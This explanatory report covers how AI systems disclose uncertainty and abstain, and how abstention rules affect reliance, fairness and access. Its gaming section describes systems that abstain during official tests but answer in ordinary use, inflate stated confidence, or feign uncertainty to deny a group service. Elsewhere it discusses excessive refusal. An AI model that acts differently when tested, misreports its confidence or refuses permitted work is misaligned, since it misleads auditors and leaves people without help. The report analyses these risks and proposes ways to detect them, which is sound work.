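| Wording of the doubt | AI right, no doubt expressed | AI right, doubt expressed | AI wrong, no doubt expressed | AI wrong, doubt expressed |
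|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Suppose doctors reacted the same way to an AI system that reads scans and expressed doubt about its 200 least certain cases, 140 of which it had read correctly. First-person doubt would lead them to correct about five errors and make about four new ones, while impersonal doubt would lead them to correct about nine and make about 16. At those rates, impersonal doubt would improve decisions only if more than about 43% of the doubtful outputs were wrong. Doctors would probably react differently from the public, but the calculation shows how flagging outputs that are mostly right can increase errors.

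Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's". They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's", although few people could say which phrase expresses more confidence. A rule that only required a system to "express uncertainty" would let providers choose phrases that hardly affect reliance.

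People are poor at guessing how confident a model is if it doesn't tell them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers and explanations from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time (chance is 50%). The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

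Steyvers and colleagues then had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers. To simulate a model that reports its confidence accurately, they kept only people's ratings of answers where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But when people also had to choose an answer themselves, on the multiple-choice questions, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make them more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the rejected one 39%. Doubt seems to help most when people have another way to find the answer, as in the 2023 experiment, where they could look for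 a better one online.

### Labels, percentages and lists

A provider can also show confidence separately from the text, as a label or a percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by university and Meta researchers, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, people saw a label for high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or no indication of confidence.

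On average, people rated the accuracy of answers that the chatbot marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and of those it marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference is statistically significant but very small, and people still considered the low-confidence answers more accurate than not. The experiment measured trust but not reliance or decision quality, because nobody had to act on an answer.

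Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest why the markings had so little effect. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share taken from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. If a law required a percentage, it would also have to require a plain explanation of what the number means.

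People's trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points when they learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 points, about three times as much, when they learned that it was wrong. A company that wants repeat customers therefore has some reason to avoid errors, but only the errors that customers discover.

A system can also disclose uncertainty through conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible answers that is longer when the system is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) randomly gave people no help, a list of fixed length, or a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people made more accurate decisions with the conformal lists than with the fixed-length lists, so the variation in length appears to have helped them.

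*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use such a list. Suppose a skin-image program lists every diagnosis with at least 15% confidence. If it gives one patient 55% for melanoma and 30% for a harmless mole, and another patient 16% and 80%, both get the same list. A doctor who sees only the list can't tell that the first patient is more urgent. It is also unclear how lists compare with other ways of showing uncertainty, such as a probability for each diagnosis. Regulators therefore have good reason to permit lists, but not yet to prefer them to probabilities.

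### Making answers easier to check

Links to sources can help people more than a statement about confidence, because people can use them to resolve their doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with pre-written answers from a fictional model called Theta. When an answer came with sources, people relied on it more if it was right and less if it was wrong. When it came with an explanation, they relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation contradicted itself.

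A rule that requires AI systems to explain their outputs could therefore make people more credulous. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Chatbots also sometimes invent sources or misreport what they contain, so a rule that requires citations would also need to require checking that each source exists and supports the claim.

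A provider can also describe the kinds of cases in which its system tends to fail. In an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three fields. A hospital could, for example, tell its radiologists that a scan-reading system often misses small tumours in dense tissue. This approach requires only good testing, not a confidence score for each output, and it resembles the list of known limitations that the FDA asks for in its draft guidance.

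Testing a system alone is not enough to predict how well people will do with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 members of the public, who used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time on their own, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Disclosing the models' 95% accuracy would have misled anyone who expected the public to do as well with them.

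### Doctors and judges

Professionals can draw on more knowledge to question a doubtful output, but a high confidence score can discourage them from doing so. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose ultrasound images of breast tissue. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI system that was right about 81% of the time, and then with the system's probability for each diagnosis also shown. High confidence raised their trust but led them to rely on the system too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low confidence made them trust and agree with the system less and take longer to decide.

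The experiment was small, and everyone used the versions of the system in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The images with high scores may also have differed in difficulty from those with low scores. Still, the result suggests that flagging only doubtful outputs may be better than showing a percentage on all of them. A flag can slow doctors down where they need to be careful, without showing them a "97%" that encourages them to stop looking. They might still treat a missing flag as reassurance, so a trial should check the unflagged cases as well.

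In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed an AI system's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. Trust rose most among the junior doctors. The display may have directed the doctors to the doubtful parts of each outline, or it may have made them feel safe enough to skim. Either explanation fits these results, and telling the two apart would require counting the errors the doctors caught.

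*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead to serious diagnostic errors, and describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to relying on it too much. It recommends giving them confidence measurements, but says a dedicated long-term study would be needed to assess the effect on their training.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required any report containing a score to include written cautions. Among other things, these tell the judge that the score draws on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The court also said that a score may not determine whether someone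 goes to prison or for how long.

The cautions list particular weaknesses, but in effect they are a general warning to judges. The ruling shows what the court expected the cautions to achieve, but it isn't evidence that they achieved it.

Researchers could test this with sentencing records. If the cautions led judges to give scores less weight, the sentences of high-scoring and low-scoring defendants with similar crimes and records should have moved closer together after July 2016. Researchers could compare this change with sentencing in a state where judges saw the same scores without cautions. But a change in sentences would show only that judges relied on the scores less. To find out whether judges decided better, researchers would also need to know which defendants would have reoffended if free, and they cannot observe that for people in prison.

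A flag on uncertain scores would tell the judge more, but the judge, like a loan officer, still could not find out what the person will do. Sargeant and colleagues also assume that officials have learned what a flag means and why uncertainty matters, so a law that required flags without training would leave out part of the design they defend.

### Matching the disclosure to the user

The evidence best supports disclosures that show people where to look and help them check. For the public, that means links to sources and plain statements of doubt in the answer itself, preferably in the first person. But people in the 2023 experiment were less willing to use a system that kept saying "I'm not sure", so providers may prefer impersonal wording for commercial reasons, even though it worked less well.

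For professionals, the most promising approach combines a description of the system's known weaknesses with a flag on individual outputs that are likely to be wrong. The threshold for the flag should depend on how professionals respond to it as well as on the model. If doctors reject many correct outputs when they see a flag, the provider should reserve it for cases with a higher error rate.

Some users have neither the knowledge to judge an answer nor a practical way to check it. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure will improve these users' estimates of the system's reliability more than their decisions. They might benefit more from a system that asks for missing information or passes the case to someone competent.

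A fixed notice costs so little that even a small benefit could justify it, but the evidence is too weak for a regulator to accept the notice as a substitute for other safeguards. A regulator could also require providers to test the display on people before release, in addition to testing the model, because people using the same model may decide well or badly depending on a phrase in the display.

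### A trial in ordinary use

A long field trial could settle much of this for one use at a time. Suppose a health service runs the same scan-reading software in many clinics. It could randomly assign each clinic to one of four versions:

- a fixed notice;
- the notice and a description of the cases the software often gets wrong;
- the notice, the description and a flag on doubtful outputs;
- the notice, the description and a system that withholds doubtful outputs and asks the doctor to decide unaided.

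Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether flagging the software's output or withholding it leads to better decisions. Comparing the clinics that use each approach would answer this question.

The investigators would record whether doctors looked again or ordered another test, whether that check found an error, and what they finally decided. Specialists would establish the correct diagnosis for a random sample of patients, so the investigators could count how often doctors followed wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. They would also need to measure how long each case took, since a flag that prevents one error but delays 50 other patients may do more harm than good.

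Such a trial would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs that doctors follow, the investigators would need about 390 wrong outputs in each group. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 3,900 cases per group. The actual number would be higher because decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. Comparing junior and senior doctors would require still more cases.

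The trial should last at least a year so investigators can compare the first month with the last. If doctors caught more errors at first but returned to their old habits by the end, trade groups would have the evidence of fatigue that is missing from their letters. If flags still reduced the number of wrong final diagnoses after a year, without causing serious delays, a legislature would have good reason to require them for that use.

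Chatbot companies could run similar trials more quickly by randomly showing different users a notice, a source or an expression of doubt. They would have to measure how accurate users' decisions are, as well as clicks and satisfaction. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people who used a language model to research cars enjoyed the search more, even when their decisions were less accurate.

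## Can abstention rules be gamed?

Once a law attaches consequences to a measurement, companies have a reason to improve their results, and they can sometimes do so without improving the product. Gaming a rule means meeting its wording while defeating its purpose, which doesn't have to involve lying. The easiest method depends on what the rule measures.

### What each rule rewards

If a law capped the error rate on answered cases at 5%, the provider of a scan reader that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong could comply by improving the software. It could also turn away the 200 people whose scans get the lowest confidence scores, losing only the fees for those scans. Or it could dilute its errors by adding 1,000 patients whose scans are so easy that the software makes no mistakes on them. It would then have 100 errors in 2,000 cases, or 5%, but the original patients would be no safer.

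A rule that bars AI systems from answering below 90% confidence rewards overstated confidence. Temperature scaling, which engineers use to correct overconfidence, can also create it. With two possible outcomes, a temperature of 0.6 turns 80% confidence into 91%. The system could then answer, though it would be just as likely to be wrong as before.

A provider could also make its system abstain in the official test and answer in ordinary use, because small changes in a prompt's wording have large effects. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that adding one line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. In another experiment, Moon trained a model to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions, but at least 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. A provider that writes the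 test prompt can therefore largely determine how often its system abstains.

A duty to disclose rewards vague text and flattering numbers. The melanoma app with 99.8% accuracy showed how much depends on the choice of metric, and the same is true of scores that penalize errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) used the published SimpleQA results of eight older language models to calculate their net scores with two different penalties for a wrong answer. The table shows four of the eight, with their ranks.

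| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| A system that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

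If providers could choose the penalty for wrong answers, the makers of o1-preview and Claude 3 Sonnet could each truthfully advertise first place among the eight models. With a high enough penalty, a system that never answers would beat all eight.

A legislature might try to encourage caution with a safe harbour, a clause that protects a company from liability when its system abstains, but this risks excessive refusal. Under the earlier scoring rule, if the user loses 9 points from an error and 1 from a delay, a system should answer above 80% confidence. A company that is liable for errors but not for delays would ignore the delay and set the threshold at 90%. If it also earned only a fifth of what a right answer is worth to the user, its best threshold would be about 98%.

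Language models may be especially prone to this. *I-CALM* (2026) told models the payoffs in the prompt and, by Moon's account, found that they responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon also cites research finding that a model trained with the option to abstain can end up abstaining every time.

### Documented gaming by banks and hospitals

Bank capital regulation is the closest real parallel to a confidence threshold. Large banks' own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default help set how much capital the banks must hold, much as an AI provider's confidence scores would determine whether its system may answer. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened when Germany introduced this system in 2007.

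The change came in stages because supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, when the estimate affected capital at one bank but not yet at the other. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where capital depended on them. If the other bank estimated a firm's risk at 1%, the bank whose capital was affected would report between 0.71% and 0.78%.

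The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Underreporting was also greatest where it saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

They consider gaming the most natural explanation but accept that others are possible. The banks did not noticeably cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system, so an inspector who looked only for altered figures on old loans would have found little. Underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform.

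Better measurement rules do not necessarily solve the problem. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that after a change meant to capture US banks' market risk more accurately, their underreporting rose by 50% and the risk they reported fell by 35%.

Hospital report cards offer a parallel to the cap on errors. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing them for heart bypass surgery. A surgeon could improve the published figures by operating better or by avoiding the sickest patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on Medicare patients and found that the report cards led hospitals and doctors to select their patients. The report cards also helped match patients with hospitals, but overall they raised spending and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients. The paper limits that conclusion to the short run.

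Hospitals can also relabel cases. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* describes a sharp rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of British hospital deaths recorded under palliative care, and treats it as a sign that hospitals were adjusting to a measure that compares actual with expected deaths. An AI provider could similarly record an abstention as an "incomplete application" to keep its coverage high.

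Publishing results does not always lead to gaming. When England published death rates for individual bowel cancer surgeons, researchers found no evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients or manipulated the data, and results improved, according to LSHTM's *No evidence of 'gaming' following publication of patient death rates*. The study compared periods before and after publication, so it could not establish why results improved.

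These cases show that professionals sometimes game rules of the same form, but they are not evidence about AI companies. Very few rules on AI abstention exist yet, and the examples involving AI are either hypothetical or experimental.

### Detecting false uncertainty

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, warn that an institution could deliberately make a model look unsure about a chosen group of people and so deny them service while appearing cautious. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this, since accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in their main experiments. They propose a test of calibration instead, which would work as follows:

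1. An auditor collects a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes and sets the largest acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy.
2. The provider commits to one version of its model with a cryptographic seal, so it can't switch models during the test.
3. The provider runs the sealed model on the reference cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the auditor that the confidence scores came from that model, without revealing how the model works.
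4. The proof groups the cases by confidence and checks the gap in each group. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

A model fails a calibration test if it reports 60% confidence on a group of cases but gets 90% of them right. The test also detects overstated confidence, so it could help enforce a confidence threshold.

Rabanser and colleagues tried the test on five kinds of data. The average gap in the table is the expected calibration error. The last column is the time the proof takes for one reference case.

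| What the model predicts | Share of cases affected | Average gap, honest model | Average gap, manipulated model | Gap at the affected confidence level | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower will repay | 2.2% | 0.9 points | 2.9 points | 11.4 points | 0.42 seconds |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 8.4% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age, from a photograph of a face | 22.9% | 6.7 | 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 seconds |
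| The subject of a photograph | 1.0% | 6.6 | 18.2 | 58.5 | Under 333 seconds |
| Artificial data | 5.3% | 3.3 | 9.1 | 37.2 | 0.03 seconds |

The manipulation showed up clearly at the affected confidence level in every case, but much less clearly in the average. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average gap of 1 to 3 points, since no model is perfectly calibrated. Under a 3-point limit, the manipulated loan and income models would both have passed. A regulator that adopts the test should therefore set a limit for each confidence level.

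Models that nobody has tampered with can also fail the test. Both photograph models had average gaps of more than 6 points before any manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues accept that miscalibration has many innocent causes, and they treat a failed test as a reason to investigate.

The test's most serious weakness is that it needs a reference dataset with enough of the people affected. In the loan experiment, these were applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. They made up 2.2% of cases, or about 194 in a reference set of 9,000, but an auditor with only 500 cases would expect 11. When the researchers removed affected cases from the reference sets, the manipulation became much harder to detect. A real auditor would not know which group to look for, so they would need data on many combinations of age, income, ethnicity and loan purpose.

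An auditor could save money by letting the provider supply the reference cases, but would have to trust the provider to choose them fairly. The auditor would also have to make sure the provider uses the sealed model for its actual customers.

Computing time also limits the test. At the speeds in the table, which the researchers measured or estimated on a laptop, checking 9,000 loan cases takes about an hour, and checking the 4,741 faces in the age test would take about 18 days. Language models are far larger, so for now the test is practical mainly for the small models that lenders and insurers often use.

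Even a perfect calibration test would show only that the model's uncertainty is genuine. If a lender had never collected enough data about a group, its model might be genuinely uncertain about that group and pass the test. The next question would be whether the lender should have collected the data.

### Reporting coverage with the error rate

The simplest defence against systems that decline hard cases is to publish coverage, the share of questions a system answers, beside the error rate. Ravikumar points out that a model with 85% accuracy that abstains on 5% of questions is very different from one with 85% accuracy that abstains on 40%. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compares systems at roughly equal coverage, because the questions a system answers are easier when it abstains more often.

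A regulator could also require a minimum coverage. Suppose the scan reader must answer at least 90% of a fixed set of 1,000 scans, with at most 5% of those answers wrong. It may decline only 100 scans. If it would misread 100 of the 1,000 when answering them all, and it declines 35 of those, it still makes 65 errors in 900 answers, or 7.2%, so its provider has to improve the software. Because the test set is fixed, the provider also can't lower the error rate by adding easy cases. But a minimum that is too high would force the system to guess on scans it should decline, so the regulator would need good evidence about how many scans are unreadable.

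The rule would have to define an abstention. Chatbots often hedge or change the subject without saying that they decline to answer. For one model that Moon tested, a grader that judged the content of each reply counted 20% as abstentions, while a check for a refusal in the first sentence counted 1%.

The test's answer key also has to be right. Ravikumar cites an estimate that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. No inspector could enforce a 5% cap with such a test, and a model that sensibly declined a faulty question would lose points.

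For general-purpose models, Ravikumar would publish scores at a range of penalties. A hospital could then look up the ranking for errors that do serious harm, and providers could not pick the penalty that suited them. Inspectors could also check a system's consistency without knowing the right answers, because a system that declines a question when the threshold is 50% should never answer it when the threshold is 90%. Moon found that one version of a model was inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of questions.

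### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score, on which lower is better, makes honest confidence the provider's best strategy. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right about a case. Its expected score depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 |

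In general, if the true chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The provider can't change the first term by misreporting. The second term is zero when the provider states its true confidence, and it grows as the stated confidence moves above or below that level.

This removes the reason to misreport only if the provider cares more about the score than about anything else that depends on its stated confidence. Overstating 70% as 90% worsens the expected score by 0.04. If the law also requires a stated confidence of 90% before the system can answer and earn a fee, the provider will exaggerate unless it loses more from the worse score than it gains from the fee. German banks faced a similar choice and apparently valued the capital they saved more than accurate estimates.

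Abstention creates another loophole. The scan reader that correctly states 95% confidence on 800 scans and 70% on the other 200 has a Brier score of 0.08. If it declines those 200 scans, its score improves to 0.0475, even though the software hasn't changed. Ravikumar therefore warns against comparing calibration between models that answer different shares of the questions. A regulator could close the loophole by requiring the system to record its confidence in every case, including those it declines.

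A good scoring rule also can't give a system knowledge it lacks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model may still misjudge its chance of being right under a rule that makes answering worthwhile only when that chance is above a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method aimed at this problem, which teaches models to adjust their abstentions to a target in the prompt. An earlier method had failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

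### Audits by group and records of declined cases

A system may decline to answer more people in one group because it knows less about them or because someone has set a stricter standard for them. The abstention rate alone doesn't show which. Ravikumar recommends publishing the abstention rate for each group with the system's accuracy on the questions it answers, and comparing questions of similar difficulty. If a medical chatbot declines many more questions in Swahili than in English but is about equally accurate on those it answers, it is probably declining where it lacks knowledge. If it is much more accurate on the Swahili questions it answers, it may be withholding answers it would have given in English.

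An auditor with a reference dataset can test this more directly by making the system answer the cases it would normally decline. In Rabanser and colleagues' loan experiment, the manipulated model was correct for 93.7% of the affected applicants, compared with 91.8% of all applicants, so an auditor who saw those answers would have had reason to question its reported uncertainty.

To show how abstention affects people, the deployer could keep a record of each case the system declines to decide. The record could include the system's confidence, the reason it gave, who took over, how long they took and what they decided. It should also include whether the person gave up. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a lender can deter applicants with a complicated review while the regulator sees few outright refusals. If 200 applicants go to review and 90 withdraw before a decision, a table of approvals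 and refusals would leave out nearly half of them.

The rise in palliative care codes suggests that deployers might also misuse the categories in these records. Inspectors could reduce the risk by rereading a random sample of files and contacting some of the people involved. These checks require staff and raise privacy questions, so they make most sense for loans, benefits and medical care, where a false refusal can do serious harm.

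### Measuring how common gaming is

Researchers could adapt the method that Behn and colleagues used on German banks. Suppose one country bars AI systems that read scans from answering below 90% confidence, and another does not. Researchers could run the same 1,000 scans through each country's version of a product. If both versions were right 90% of the time, but average confidence was 95% where the rule applied and 90% where it didn't, the rule would be a likely cause of the higher confidence.

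A difference in one product would be weak evidence, since companies update their models for many reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the difference appeared across many providers and was largest for those that would lose the most business by declining cases. An unusual number of scores just above 90%, with few just below, would be another warning sign.

To detect gaming by refusal, researchers could compare the cases that systems declined before and after a cap on errors took effect. If the system would have got most of the newly declined cases wrong, the cap was working as intended. If refusals rose most for sicker patients whose scans the system had been reading correctly, providers would be repeating the pattern that Dranove and colleagues found in heart surgery. Researchers could also send a system the same cases twice, openly as part of an official test and anonymously as ordinary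 customers, to see whether it abstains equally often.

If such studies found no differences after a few years, regulators could rely on published figures and occasional inspections. Large differences would greatly strengthen the case for independent test sets and cryptographic proofs. Either way, regulators would need to collect the first set of scores before announcing a threshold, because companies could start adjusting their models once they knew it.

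## Who loses access when systems decline to answer?

Even when an AI system reports its uncertainty accurately, each case it declines leaves someone who has to seek help elsewhere. That person may see a specialist the same afternoon, wait weeks for an appointment or get no help at all. How well abstention works therefore depends on what other help is available.

### How the fallback changes the result

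A system might get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, with 60 of those errors among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If it hands those 200 to human reviewers who get 40 wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 80. If the reviewers are rushed or lack information and get 80 wrong, the total rises to 120. The cases hardest for the system may also be the hardest for people.

Now suppose that 800 of the cases come from one group of people and 200 from another, and that the system declines 120 in the larger group (15%) and 80 in the smaller one (40%). If it would have been wrong on 30% of the declined cases in each group, the results depend on the fallback like this:

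| Fallback | Larger group (800 people) | Smaller group (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who get 20% wrong | 12 fewer errors (1.5 per 100 people) | 8 fewer errors (4 per 100) |
| People who get 40% wrong | 12 more errors (1.5 per 100) | 8 more errors (4 per 100) |
| Nobody | 120 people get no answer; 84 would have got a right one | 80 people get no answer; 56 would have got a right one |

The smaller group gains more per person from a good fallback and loses more from a bad one. Total errors can also fall while the smaller group's errors rise. If people get 12 of the larger group's 120 declined cases wrong and 28 of the smaller group's 80, total errors fall to 80, but the smaller group has four more errors than if the system had answered everything.

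### Accuracy gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gave the first evidence that abstention can widen accuracy gaps. They studied five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients doctors have not yet diagnosed.

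Declining doubtful cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but helped much less with the group on which each model was least accurate. When the model that compared pairs of sentences answered only half the cases instead of all of them, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which involved hair colour in photographs, it fell as the model declined more cases.

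A model's accuracy for a group can fall when it declines to answer uncertain cases, because it may be more confident in its wrong answers about that group than in its right ones. Suppose it would be right for 60 of 100 people in the group. If it declines to answer for 30 of the 100, including 25 it would have gotten right, then 35 of its remaining 70 answers are right, and its accuracy drops from 60% to 50%.

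Requiring equal abstention rates would not solve this problem, because the model answers confidently in cases it should decline. Jones and colleagues had more success by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Declining doubtful cases then improved accuracy for each group. This method requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, and they often don't.

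Later researchers have designed systems that balance abstentions across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that developers usually check only broad groups, such as men and women, and miss smaller ones within them. It adds that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most, because a model has little data about them. It proposes using evidence from the larger groups that contain a small subgroup, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

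Conformal prediction, which produces lists of possible answers, can also help some groups more than others. Developers can calibrate the lists separately for each group so that they contain the right answer at the same rate for everyone, such as 90%. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this makes decisions fairer. They had 600 people identify occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some people saw lists and others worked alone.

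The table compares the group of cases the lists helped most with the group they helped least. A value of 1 means the lists improved people's odds of a right answer equally in both groups.

| Task | Groups compared | Ordinary lists | Lists calibrated for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age of the person shown | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender of the subject | 1.12 | 1.33 |
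| Emotion from a voice | Gender of the speaker | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Calibrating separately for each group made outcomes less equal in all three tasks. To reach 90% for a group on which the model is less accurate, the developer has to lengthen that group's lists, and longer lists help people less. Some differences for single groups were not statistically significant, but the pattern was consistent. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for lists of equal length instead, and *Beyond Procedure* (2026) has since developed that approach. A regulator that required the same error rate for every group could therefore make people's final decisions less fair.

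### Uncertainty thresholds under UK discrimination law

A UK lender could face a discrimination claim over abstention even if it used the same threshold for everyone. Sargeant and colleagues examine two hypothetical systems, one that helps a lender decide on loans and one that helps a judge estimate whether someone will reoffend.

Lenders have served some groups poorly in the past, so applicants from those groups tend to have incomplete credit histories, and a model's predictions about them are less certain. If the model withholds uncertain predictions, these applicants go to manual review more often. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay could go through different processes because the lender has less data about one person's group.

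The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold probably doesn't directly discriminate, because a model can be uncertain for many reasons and its uncertainty is not a close enough proxy for race or sex.

The Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A threshold could be indirectly discriminatory if it sent 40% of one ethnic group, but only 15% of another, to a slower and less consistent review.

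The lender would then have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding wrongful refusals is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that its officers make fewer errors on these cases without the software, and that no less discriminatory method would work. Sargeant and colleagues suggest three such methods: recalibrating the model, setting thresholds for each group, and showing the prediction with an uncertainty flag.

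Sargeant and colleagues consider the flag easier to defend because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer keeps a prediction that may still be useful. The main danger is that an officer will see a favourable but uncertain prediction and refuse the loan anyway, perhaps out of prejudice. They cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most people who override a model do no better than chance or favour those already advantaged. They describe it as a study of lenders, but it examined bail judges, so it is more relevant to their reoffending example.

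The public sector equality duty also applies in that example. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was. A police force buying software to predict reoffending would similarly need to ask the supplier how well calibrated the predictions are for women and for ethnic minorities.

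Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags on the condition that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, staff are trained to use them, and flags are rare enough that people keep noticing them. They add that the deployer should record the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the person agreed or disagreed with the prediction. If those records showed that flags led to biased decisions, the flags could be unlawful too.

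A flag could also weaken an applicant's rights under data protection law. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law has allowed most fully automated decisions, but people can contest significant ones and ask for a person to intervene. Those rights apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender could employ someone who sees the flags but approves whatever the software suggests, then argue that the rights don't apply. It is not yet clear in law whether that argument would succeed.

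### Rejected photographs in eye clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's software to look for diabetic eye disease. The software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess, and many clinics had no room dark enough to take good ones. The protocol was to refer patients with rejected photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the picture.

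The software's caution might have been sensible in a hospital with an eye doctor on site. In these clinics, rejections burdened patients who had come for screening partly because specialists were scarce.

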